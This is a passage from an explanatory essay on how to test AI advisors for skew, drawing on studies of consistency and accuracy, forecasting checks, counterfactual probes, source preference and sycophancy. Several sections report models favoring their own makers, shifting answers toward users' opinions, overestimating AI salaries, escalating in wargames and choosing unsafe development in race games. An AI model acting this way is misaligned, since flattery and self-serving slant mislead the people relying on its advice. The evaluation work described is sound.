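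Results on medical questions are equally uneven. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) found no clear link between consistency and accuracy on clinical questions, and the model with the highest accuracy on most of the tests was only moderately consistent. *CancerGUIDE* (2025) compared consistency with accuracy within each of eight models asked to predict the treatment path that cancer guidelines recommend. The correlation was 0.93 for one version of GPT-5 and −0.65 for DeepSeek-R1, though a second way of scoring DeepSeek-R1's predictions gave 0.13.

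Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether a model's output is consistent with its later judgment of that output. In one of their 12 tests, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. They compared the scores of ten models with how often each model repeated clinical errors that physicians had confirmed.

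The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. A rise of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake (p = 0.036). But a given model was not detectably more or less prone to mistakes on the medical concepts it handled more consistently (p = 0.66).

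The study tested only ten models, and consistency may not be the cause of the link it found with accuracy. A model that tends to say yes would approve its own work and so look consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig couldn't fully separate that tendency from real consistency. The link also weakened a good deal when they dropped one test, which checks whether a model will write and then endorse an answer with incomplete reasoning. That resembles a common clinical mistake in their data, in which broadly correct advice leaves out a warning. The study is stronger evidence against choosing the most consistent model by default than for choosing an inconsistent one.

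The earlier formula for mean squared error, b² + σ²/n, may explain why the results differ so much. The table shows six hypothetical advisors that each answer once. Only the noise varies among the first group of three, and only the skew varies among the other three.

| Noise, with a skew of 1 point | Typical error | Skew, with noise of 1 point | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.4 points | 0 points | 1.0 point |
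| 3 points | 3.2 points | 3 points | 3.2 points |
| 6 points | 6.1 points | 6 points | 6.1 points |

Ranking the first three advisors by consistency also ranks them by accuracy. The other three look equally consistent, though one has a typical error six times as large as another's. If the advisors with less noise also had more skew, the correlation would be negative. A correlation found on exam questions therefore helps the insurer only if advisors estimating error rates differ from each other in the same way as models answering exam questions. There is little reason to expect this similarity when the main worry is skew from training text or the supplier's figures.

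### Logical checks on forecasts

The best case for consistency comes from forecasting, which is relevant to racing advice because the outcomes may be years away. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether logical checks run today predict how accurate a forecaster will be. They used ten rules that any set of probabilities must obey. Under the negation rule, for example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add to 100%.

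The conditional rule is more demanding. Suppose that a laboratory asks an advisor for three probabilities:

- that a rival will release a stronger system this year (60%);
- that the laboratory will lose its largest customer if the rival does so (50%);
- that both will happen.

The third answer has to be 60% × 50% = 30%. If the advisor says 45%, at least one of the three numbers is wrong. But 20%, 10% and 2% would also be consistent, and a laboratory that got those answers would feel far less pressure to hurry.

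To measure how badly a forecaster broke each rule, Paleka and colleagues calculated the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. If a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, it should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. It would spend $1.10 and always get back $1. They counted violations at least this large as failures. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check in more than half of cases.

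They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that a low score alone doesn't show how much a model has learned about individual questions. If 10% of the events happen, a forecaster who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't.

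The researchers tested eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on questions taken from forecasting websites or written from news articles. A positive correlation in the table means that forecasters who broke a rule more badly also tended to have worse Brier scores.

| Check | Forecasting websites | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional, as in the example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
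| Conditional, with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency carries some information about accuracy. The combined checks correlated slightly more strongly with the forecasters' Brier scores than error rates on the MMLU exam did (0.55 and 0.38). The 0.92 is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of 40 correlations, from ten checks, two sets of questions and two ways of measuring violations. Paleka and colleagues also say that they tested a limited range of forecasters, and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

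The insurer's probes most resemble the paraphrase check, since both compare two prompts that should get the same answer. That check was a weak predictor on the news questions, probably because a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to every question passes the paraphrase check, the negation check and one other. By the same arithmetic, it passes seven of the ten checks. It fails both conditional checks in the table, because 50% × 50% is 25%, not the 50% the forecaster gave. A check that an uninformative answer can't pass is more likely to separate good forecasters from bad ones.

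Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, such as a basic version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, as a precaution because they expected including them to make the correlation look stronger. The correlation therefore describes only forecasters already known to do better than always forecasting 50%. A laboratory with a new advisor and no outcomes to score it against can't tell whether its advisor belongs in that group.

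### Making forecasts more consistent

Paleka and colleagues found that making a model's forecasts more consistent did not reliably make them more accurate. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, gets GPT-4o mini's answers to a question and some logically related ones, adjusts the answers until they satisfy a consistency rule, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the program used, but not reliably on other rules.

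In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) use an election to show why correcting an inconsistency may not make every forecast more accurate. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts are inconsistent because any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest correction sets both chances to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse. The inconsistency shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but not which one to change.

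The researchers compared several methods for correcting GPT-5.1's forecasts. For their own method, they trained a smaller model to read the reasoning behind a group of related forecasts and revise those forecasts together.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in violations of the ordering rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction that obeys the rules | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained language model makes the corrections | +4.0% | −100% |
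| Average of ten separate forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Trained model makes the corrections | −9.3% | −83% |

One method of removing every violation made the forecasts slightly more accurate, and another made them less accurate. Averaging ten forecasts improved accuracy more than either method, though it left about half the violations in place. The trained model was the most accurate, but real outcomes made up about a third of its training objective, so it was trained for accuracy as well as consistency. When Yuan and colleagues removed the written reasoning from the model's input, the improvement shrank to 2.7%.

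Training a model to forecast can also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied the ten checks to a small open model before and after such training. Violations fell on most checks (by 33% on paraphrases, under the betting measure) but rose on negation. This fits the idea that a forecaster that understands the world better will contradict itself less often, but it doesn't follow that greater consistency indicates better understanding.

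The checks may also be getting less useful for distinguishing between models. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) scored language models on two kinds of logical consistency, and most did extremely well.

### From a ranking of models to one answer

Even a correlation of 0.92 between consistency and accuracy would not show that a particular forecast is accurate, because it compares forecasters by their averages over many questions. A forecaster with an excellent average can still give a 90% probability to an event that doesn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.81 on that question, and its average won't show in advance which question that will be.

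A pattern across models can also disappear within one model, as it did for Mancoridis and Hitzig. Comparisons across models can help someone choose an advisor, provided they cover similar models and questions, but deciding whether to believe a current advisor's answer requires evidence from within a single model. The finance and science tests are more relevant to that decision because they compare consistent and inconsistent answers to individual questions. Their factors of 1.2 to 2.3 are a better guide to the value of a pass than any correlation across forecasters.

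Suppose the insurer knows its AI system's true error rate is either 4%, as the advisor says, or 9%. Its clerks' error rate is 6%, so delegating to the system would prevent 200 mistakes per 10,000 claims if the advisor is right and add 300 if it is wrong. An insurer that cares only about the number of mistakes should delegate if the probability that the advisor is right exceeds 60%.

If the insurer starts at 50%, the factor of 1.5 from the finance exams raises the probability to about 61%, which only just justifies delegation. The factor of 1.2 for GPT-4.1 raises it to only 54%, so the insurer should keep its clerks. An insurer that starts at 45% should keep its clerks under either factor, since even the larger one raises the probability to only about 56%.

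## Choosing what to vary when the advice is about AI

A counterfactual probe can reveal a skew only if the skew differs between the two prompts, so what the tester swaps determines what the probe can find. The insurer's tester swapped one AI supplier for another and learned nothing about how the advisor treats AI in general. Suppose the tester writes a fifth prompt, in which an outside firm of human claims handlers would take over the work. The firm has the same stated track record as the AI system, and its true error rate at the insurer would also be 9%. The advisor estimated an error rate of 4% for the AI, but it estimates 7% for the firm.

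### Splitting the shared skew

The new swap reveals a 3-point gap, which accounts for part of the advisor's 5-point error. It doesn't reveal the other 2 points, which come from neglecting the mistakes any newcomer makes while learning an insurer's rules. The track record omits these mistakes because it comes from clients where the supplier had already settled in, and the advisor makes no allowance for them, whether the newcomer is a person or a machine. In the earlier formula, b = −5 is the sum of a leaning toward AI (−3) and a neglect of handover mistakes (−2), and comparing the AI with the firm cancels the second term.

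A tester who sees 4% and 7% also can't tell which figure is closer to the truth. The same gap would appear if the advisor were right about the AI and too pessimistic about people. Changing "hand the claims over" to "keep the clerks" wouldn't expose the neglected mistakes either, because it removes a real drawback and so changes the right answer. The tester would need outside evidence to know by how much.

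| Swap | What a difference can expose | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The advisor's maker for a rival AI company | Favor toward its own maker | A leaning toward or against AI in general |
| An AI system for people with the same track record | A leaning toward or against AI | Neglect of the costs of any handover |
| An AI job or course for a similar one in computing | A leaning toward AI within computing | Optimism about computing as a whole |
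| One country or company for another in a race | Favor toward a particular competitor | A leaning toward speed, or toward restraint, whoever is racing |

### Job titles, salaries and degrees

The title swap by Trabelsi and colleagues, which raised predicted salaries, was one part of a larger study of pro-AI bias. They began with open-ended advice, asking 11 models for their top five investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas. None of the 100 prompts (20 questions in five wordings each) mentioned AI. An AI option appeared in 75% of the lists and, when it did, usually came first (average rank 1.23). Nearly every list about study or startups included AI, compared with 61% of the career lists and 41% of the investment lists.

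The researchers call this prominence rather than bias because there is no authoritative standard for how often AI should appear in such a list. AI may have been the best field to study. The wording may also have contributed, since every prompt asked for the "top", "best" or "most promising" options at that moment. The researchers cite other work in which such wording made models recommend AI more often.

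The salary estimates could be checked against wage records for 2,004 jobs from US labour filings, half in AI and half outside it. The two halves were matched on occupation, state, industry, year and wage level. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%. All 11 models overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for the matched jobs, by between 5 and 19 percentage points. Without the wage records, a comparison of the two groups would have shown the 7.5-point gap but not the 3.5% overestimate common to both.

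The title swap used pairs drawn from these jobs, and the AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.2%. Some of that increase was warranted, because a job title carries some information about pay, and the AI jobs in these pairs had salaries 2.7% higher than their matches. A tester who expected no change would wrongly count the whole increase as bias. If the models predicted $100,000 under the ordinary title, they would predict about $110,200 under the AI title, but the records support only about $102,700. The prediction would therefore be about 7% too high (1.102 ÷ 1.027). Without the wage records, the swap could not have shown how much of the models' response to the title was warranted.

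Those records give only the prevailing wage, the standard rate for an occupation in an area, and employers may pay more. Because the researchers matched jobs on occupation and wage level, the standard rates could differ only slightly between matched jobs. If employers pay AI specialists well above the standard rate, then more than 2.7% of the response was warranted and the true bias is smaller than 7%. The researchers also point out that nobody knows what a given job would have paid under the other title, so the swap can't establish which of the two predictions was wrong.

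Their last experiment uses counts, which avoids the problem with wages. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a college program awarded in a year, for 304 annual records of AI programs and 304 of neighboring computing programs at similar institutions. Because 209 of the yearly totals were zero, the researchers added one to every count before comparing. The estimates for AI programs were about 28% more inflated. If the models had been exactly right about the other programs, an excess of that size would mean predicting 8 awards for an AI program that made 6, because (8 + 1) ÷ (6 + 1) is about 1.29.

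General enthusiasm for technology would not explain this result, since both groups were in computing. The excess was 39% when the researchers compared AI with computer science alone, though that comparison had only 84 records. The excess was only 15% among programs that had a record from the year before. Some of the 28% excess may therefore come from programs so new that few students had finished, which may not have been accounted for in the models.

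### Swapping one AI company for another

When a user asks an AI model about the future of AI, the company that made the model has a stake in the answer. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), a user asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst and mentions a possible investment in a named AI company. The choice of company has no bearing on the chance of a crash, but Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic, their maker, than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In another test, the user asked whether AI companies would reach human-level AI with language models, and the prompt included a tweet that criticized language models and tagged one of the companies. The pattern was the same.

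Both questions matter to a laboratory deciding how fast to go. Passing the swap tells the laboratory little about the forecasts themselves, though, since a model could put the chance of a crash far too low for every company. Betley and colleagues make a related point, that a model with no difference between prompts may be free of the influence they were testing for, or may simply not prefer one company to the other. (They also developed most of their tests on Claude models first, so they advise against using the results to rank developers.)

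Asking the advisor to explain its reasoning is a poor substitute for the swap. When asked about the AI bubble, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged that its estimate was biased.

GPT's pass didn't carry over to another task. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and fixed their analysis plan in advance. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favorably than expected from how they discussed other companies'. They found no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. The largest effect, for xAI, was 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean complete favor toward the maker and complete hostility toward everyone else.

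OpenAI's models therefore looked neutral in one study and partial in the other. Differences in model versions may explain some of that, but so may differences in the tasks, since one required a probability and the other an open-ended discussion. The insurer's tester should run the identity probe on the question the insurer will ask. Finke and Casper measured favor relative to other companies, so the result would have been zero if all 21 models had played down every AI company's troubles equally.

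### The same content under another name

Studies of source preference put the same content under different names. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on pairs of news stories, research papers or products with equivalent content and different sources. The larger models had strong preferences among sources, and these depended on the subject. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. That is sensible, but it means a preference found on one kind of task may vanish or reverse on another. An advisor that treats two suppliers alike for writing software might still favor one of them for insurance claims.

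Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared items from different sites where one met one fewer of the user's requirements. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it avoided, and the model chose only one of them, it chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites the other way round it did so 2% of the time, and with two neutral sites 19%. (These are medians across models and kinds of search.)

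Items from the preferred sites might have been better in ways that the researchers didn't measure, so they also swapped the site names on pairs of items that met the same requirements. For shopping, models were 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to choose the same product when it carried a preferred site's name, depending on the model. The effect was smaller for research papers, at 9 to 21 points.

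The models also tended to prefer the same sites. For 10 of the 12 sites that appeared most often, no model preferred the site while another avoided it. This makes it harder to detect one advisor's leaning by asking another.

The most useful finding for the insurer is that models rely more on a name they prefer when facts are missing. Some product descriptions gave no price even though the user had set a limit, and models would justify choosing a preferred shop's product by reasoning that the shop was usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, the preferred shop's share of choices fell in all five models they tested, by 3 to 28 points, but the models still chose it most of the time. Telling the models that the shop had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference, and Khan and colleagues likewise had little success in telling models to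 disregard the source. A tester should therefore give the advisor the full track record, but shouldn't expect that to remove the preference.

### Swapping countries and companies in a race

Advice about AI racing is harder to test. Several studies swap the countries in strategic or legal scenarios and find differences in the responses. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) reports that models often recommended less escalation and intervention to countries such as China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. It treats these differences as biases, but countries have different forces and alliances, so some of the difference in advice could be warranted. Swapping the countries alone can't show how much.

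*Poli-Bias* (2026) removes that ambiguity by giving a model two legally identical conflicts with the countries' roles swapped. A judge model then rates how far the two legal analyses differ, from 0 for no inconsistency to 3. An advisor that misread the law in the same way both times would score 0. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) defines in advance what an unbiased answer would be in each of its tests. These baselines can show which way a model leans, but they describe even treatment of countries, not the wisest course of action.

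An advisor that leans toward escalation could pass all of these country swaps, because if it urges every side to escalate, swapping their names won't change its advice. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier wargame study in which five models each played eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis. The crisis began with an invasion, a cyberattack or neither. Every model escalated at first in every scenario.

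*It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) is the closest of these studies to the AI race, since its 79 scenarios include disputes over technology export controls. The models had to choose which of two countries had acted more justifiably, and each kind of scenario also appeared with the roles reversed. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favored China in export-control disputes with odds of about 1.7 to 1, far below its average of about 18 to 1 across all topics. But judging which country was in the right is a different task from advising a country whether to speed up AI development.

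Pham and colleagues had models play unnamed companies in a development race and choose between speed and safety. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33% and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, while human players chose it 56% of the time. The researchers compared the models with human play and with a game-theory model, which predicts almost constant unsafe play at low and medium risk and almost none at high risk. Neither comparison shows whether a model chose correctly. The researchers say that models need not copy people, and the game-theory model predicts which strategies would spread in a population, not what one company should do. They scored one small model against known answers, but only on its understanding of the game. It recalled the rules 97% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time.

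None of these studies scores racing advice against a reference answer, and people who have thought hard about racing still disagree about what that answer would be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race to artificial general intelligence, but reports that the heads of leading AI companies argue that democracies must build it before authoritarian states do. A country swap can show that an advisor favors one side, but there is so far no evidence of this kind on whether its advice about racing is good.

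### Where a shared skew could come from

The best experimental evidence concerns preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of responses with one marked as better. Song and colleagues invented shops with names like Kelto and Varnis and trained three small models to choose the product that better met a request. In one version, the better product came from one particular shop in 80% of the pairs. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. They chose it about half the time when the better products in training were split evenly between shops.

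Every training label in that experiment was correct, and the models still learned a shortcut. An advisor could learn to favor AI in the same way if the AI option was more often labeled the better one in its training examples. This is conjecture, since the experiment was about shops rather than AI.

Bladon and Bent compared seven small models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China beforehand and strongly favorable afterwards. In six of the seven, opinion of China moved in the direction you would expect from the developer's home region, though a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. The researchers can't say which part of the training was responsible or whether any developer intended the change. They also acknowledge that the raw models may have had preferences that a multiple-choice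 test didn't reveal.

Developers can also skew advice through the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Finke and Casper cite a statement by xAI's head of engineering about a change to the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, that targeted sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An instruction about AI, such as one to be cautious about replacing workers, would precede both prompts in a probe, so its effect would cancel out when the answers are compared. A tester who suspects such an instruction could compare answers from the website with answers from the API, which may not include the same instructions.

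The text that models learn from is a more speculative explanation. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that public writing links AI with growth and innovation, and that telling a model it is an AI assistant may strengthen the link, but they didn't test either idea. Khan and colleagues offer shared web text as a possible reason why different models rank sources alike. Training text may also push the other way. The workplace study offers it as a possible reason why models kept recommending augmentation over full automation.

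People's attitudes are another possible source of a skew against AI. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), 500 participants rated the quality of advice, giving an average of 3.91 to advice labeled as human-written and 3.60 to advice labeled as AI-written. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) likewise said they strongly preferred comments labeled as written by a person, with or without help from AI. If the people who rate a model's replies during training share this attitude, they might reward replies that recommend human judgment. But they usually compare two AI-written replies, so the label would give neither an advantage. Neither study examined how such ratings affect a model's training.

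Outdated training data could have the same effect. Suppose AI claims systems got 12% of claims wrong when the advisor's training data ended, and a newer system gets 5% wrong. An advisor that relies on what it learned might estimate 10% for every supplier's current system. The signed error is +5 points, and the insurer keeps its clerks, who get 6% wrong, when it should have delegated to the new system. Swapping suppliers would not reveal the error, because the estimate is the same for all of them. Swapping the AI for a human firm might reveal a gap, but the tester would not know whether old information or a prejudice against machines caused it. Adding the new system's audited results to the prompt would help to separate the two, since an advisor that was only out of date should then lower its estimate.

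## Changing the facts to see whether the advice follows

An insurer runs a fact-change test when it adds a new system's audited results to the prompt to see whether a pessimistic estimate falls. The test is needed because an advisor can pass every opinion and identity probe by ignoring most of the prompt. An advisor that answers 4% regardless of the supplier, the user's opinion or the track record gives perfectly consistent but useless advice.

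*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) includes a simple check for this kind of rigidity. Eight models made decisions under institutional rules, and emotional stories about the people involved hardly changed the outcomes. When an added line reversed the decision rule, seven of the eight models followed the new rule. Those seven could change their decisions, so rigidity doesn't explain why the stories had so little effect on them. But following an instruction is easier than weighing a fact, so a tester of advice should change the facts themselves.

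### Building the test

Researchers used this idea before today's chatbots. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) paired invariance tests of language software with "directional expectation" tests, in which an edit should move the answer in a known direction. To test software that rates how positive a text is, they added phrases such as "You are lame" to tweets about airlines. The software failed if its rating rose by more than 0.1. Google's commercial product failed 34.6% of the time.

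They also used one kind of edit, changing a person's name, to test both whether a model keeps its answer when it should and whether it changes its answer when it should. The model BERT had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing. Changing the name in both questions should not affect the answer, while changing it in only one should make the questions different. BERT failed the first test 11.8% of the time and the second 35.1%, so the first test alone would have made it look much better than it was.

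The insurer's tester could build a fact-change test in four steps:

1. Choose one fact that bears on the error rate, such as the number of mistakes in an audit of 1,000 claims.
2. Write down how far the estimate should move, and what range will count as a pass.
3. Write two prompts that differ only in that fact, with 40 mistakes in one and 100 in the other.
4. Send both prompts repeatedly, as in a counterfactual probe, and check whether the average estimate moves by the expected amount.

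The second step is the hardest. If the advisor had only the audit to go on, its estimate should rise by 6 points, from 4% to 10%. But a sensible advisor also uses what it knows about similar systems. Suppose this background knowledge deserves as much weight as an audit of 250 claims. The 1,000-claim audit in the prompt then gets a weight of 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 250) = 0.8, and the estimate should rise by 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 points. If the audit covered only 50 claims (2 mistakes in one prompt and 5 in the other), its weight would be 50 ÷ 300, and the estimate should rise by only 1 point. A tester who insisted on 6 points would fail an advisor that correctly gave a small sample little weight. For the 1,000-claim audit, it is fairer to accept a range of rises, such as 4.5 to 6 points.

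When it is unclear how much the advice should change, the tester can check only whether it changes in the right direction. One pair of cases then shows little, because an advisor that changes its answers at random gets the direction right half the time. Such an advisor would get ten in a row right only about once in 1,000 tries.

Even the direction of an effect can be hard to guess. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) reports that language models predicting the effects of policies were right 69.3% of the time on two-sided cases, where the direction of the effect matters most. They were right only 38% of the time on right-to-carry gun laws and 39% on daycare fines, two cases with counter-intuitive results. A tester's intuition could fail on the same cases, and so could another AI model asked for an answer key. The expected change in the advice should therefore come from arithmetic or known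 outcomes.

Changing two facts together can hide the effect of each. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the prompts included earlier cases, whose facts and recorded outcomes pushed a model's decision in opposite directions. A tester who changed both might see no change in the decision and wrongly conclude that the model had ignored them.

The tester should also score the estimate, not just the recommendation. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested seven models on identical risks worded as gains or as losses. The category of recommendation changed in 32% of the groups of prompts, but the recommendation flipped between yes and no in only 0.6%. The wording should have had no effect, but a yes-or-no score can also miss a model's response to a change in the facts. An estimate can respond appropriately to an audit without crossing the 6% threshold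 at which the insurer's decision changes.

### Betting on a human expert or an algorithm

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) effectively tested whether models change whom they rely on when the facts change. Each prompt described a task, such as predicting heart disease, and listed ten cases with a human expert's prediction, an algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. The model then had to bet $100 on one of them to get the next case right. The researchers ran each model 200 times on each of six tasks. The human was the better predictor in half of the runs and the algorithm in the other half.

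The right bet is easy to work out beforehand. If all accuracy rates are equally likely at the start, a predictor that got nine out of ten right is about 97% likely to be more accurate than one that got five out of ten right. There might be reasons to expect more from algorithms in general, but a model's bet on an algorithm with the worse record would be justified only if the starting odds favored the algorithm by about 30 to 1.

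The eight models, which the researchers tested in mid-2024, mostly preferred the algorithm. A model that always chose the better predictor would bet on the algorithm half of the time. They did so about 70% of the time when predicting student performance or reoffending. On heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the human 35%, and made no choice in the rest. Llama-3-8B bet on the algorithm in every run of the reoffending task, so its choice did not depend on which predictor was better, the one fact that should have decided the bet.

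The researchers fitted a regression to the bets, comparing the smaller and larger model from each family. Its coefficients imply these chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task:

| Models | When the human is better | When the algorithm is better |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | Over 99% |

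When the human was better than the algorithm, the smaller 2024 models did worse than chance. Counting how often each model chose the algorithm wouldn't have been enough to find the good advisors, because Llama-3.1-8B bet more or less at random, and random bets split about as evenly between people and algorithms as perfect ones.

As a control, Bo and colleagues repeated two of the tasks with an algorithm in both roles. In one task, the algorithms were named A and B, and A got 50% of the bets. In the other, the names were random strings. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored one string, probably by chance, and without that model the bets split 52 to 48. The human and algorithm labels, rather than the layout of the prompt, therefore probably caused the original preference.

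The researchers also asked the same models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, with no track record for either. Every model gave the human a higher average rating, by between 5 and 31 points. An insurer that asked its advisor how much it trusted algorithms could have concluded that the advisor was biased against them, even though the advisor's bets were biased in their favor.

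In January 2026 the researchers repeated both experiments with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models nearly always bet on the better predictor, and their remaining preference for the algorithm was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). The preference may not have disappeared, because among the smaller models the odds of a right bet were still about four times as high when the algorithm was better, compared with nearly eight times in 2024. But the newer models made so few mistakes that this difference had little practical effect. Their average stated trust in the algorithm and the human was now roughly equal, though all six rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict.

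This result is encouraging for an insurer with a recent model, but it is easy to choose between a source that was right nine times out of ten and one that was right five times. The insurer has to choose between error rates of 4%, 6% and 9%, and a preference for algorithms might return when the records are that close. Song and colleagues found that models rely more on a preferred name when facts are missing, which is a reason to test whether the preference returns.

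### When the user's opinion is evidence

In an opinion probe, any shift in the advice toward the user's opinion counts as a fault. That is unfair when the opinion carries information about the right answer, as some opinions do.

Suppose the advisor thinks that a claims system is equally likely to have an error rate of 4% or 9%, so its estimate is 6.5%. The user then says "I have my doubts." If this user has watched the system at work, the doubts may be evidence about the error rate. Say that such users voice doubts 60% of the time when the rate is 9% and 30% of the time when it is 4%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of 9% then rises from one half to two thirds, and the estimate should rise to about 7.3%. A user who knows nothing about the system is equally likely to have doubts in either case, so the estimate should stay at 6.5%. The tester can avoid the ambiguity by stating in every prompt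 that the user has seen no results from the system.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, and how likely the outcome is given the evidence. The first three answers determine what the fourth should be, so the researchers can compare that value with the model's actual answer. They then ask the fourth question again after adding that the user, or a named third person, predicts the outcome. The third person serves as a control because a stranger's opinion is evidence too, even when given without reasons.

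In the main comparison, all the models moved further toward an opinion when the user held it than when a third person did, though the difference was small in some models. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.398 in log odds toward the user's opinion and by 0.323 toward the third person's. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B shifted toward the user's opinion but not toward the third person's.

The researchers also found that sycophancy can hide a failure to update. Suppose an advisor puts the chance that the claims system is worse than the clerks at 20%. It also says that a bad first week would be 60% likely if the system is worse and 20% likely if it isn't. After a bad first week, the chance that the system is worse should be

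(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 43%

but the advisor says 30%. It has given the bad week too little weight. Now a sceptical user's opinion pushes the answer up to 42%. The advisor has failed an opinion probe and ended up almost exactly right. An enthusiastic user would have pushed it further from the right answer. If consistency training then taught the advisor to ignore the user, it would say 30% to everyone and pass.

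Atwell and colleagues call this a compensatory distortion. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had updated too little, a push from the user reduced its typical error by 9 percentage points, and when it had updated too much, a push raised the error by 3. For GPT-4o mini, the reduction and the increase were both 10 points. Over all cases the two effects nearly cancelled in both models, so an overall average would have made sycophancy look harmless. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because raising an answer that is already too high must make it worse. The effect sizes are also rough, since most of the models were small and a language model wrote much of the evidence. Human annotators rated 77% of one sample of that evidence as high-quality, and 92% of another.

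A model's answers can be consistent with each other under Bayes' rule and still be inaccurate. If half of claims systems of this kind are in fact worse than clerks, the advisor should have started at 50% and moved to 75% after the bad week. An advisor that moved from 20% to 43% would be coherent, but its final answer would be 32 percentage points too low.

### Less sycophantic or just harder to move

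If a user's opinion and an audit are both evidence, an advisor that has learned to resist users may also resist audits. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* using multiple-choice exam questions. They added to each question a sentence endorsing an answer the model hadn't chosen, and attributed that answer either to the user or to a source such as a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. The sentence endorsed a wrong answer in the half of the questions that the model had first answered correctly, and the right answer in the other half, which it had got wrong.

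The researchers call a change of answer warranted if the source gives good enough reason for it at the time, even if the new answer turns out to be wrong. That is a sensible rule for advice, since an advisor can't be expected to know when a reliable source has made a rare mistake. These are the results for two of the four leading models they tested:

| Model | Adopts the user's answer | Adopts a credible source's answer |
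|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 kept its answer about three times in four when a credible source contradicted it, including on questions it had answered incorrectly, yet an opinion probe would make it look like a much better advisor than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 changed its answer far too often when users disagreed, but it distinguished more between a user and a credible source (a difference of 20 points, compared with 6 for Opus 5).

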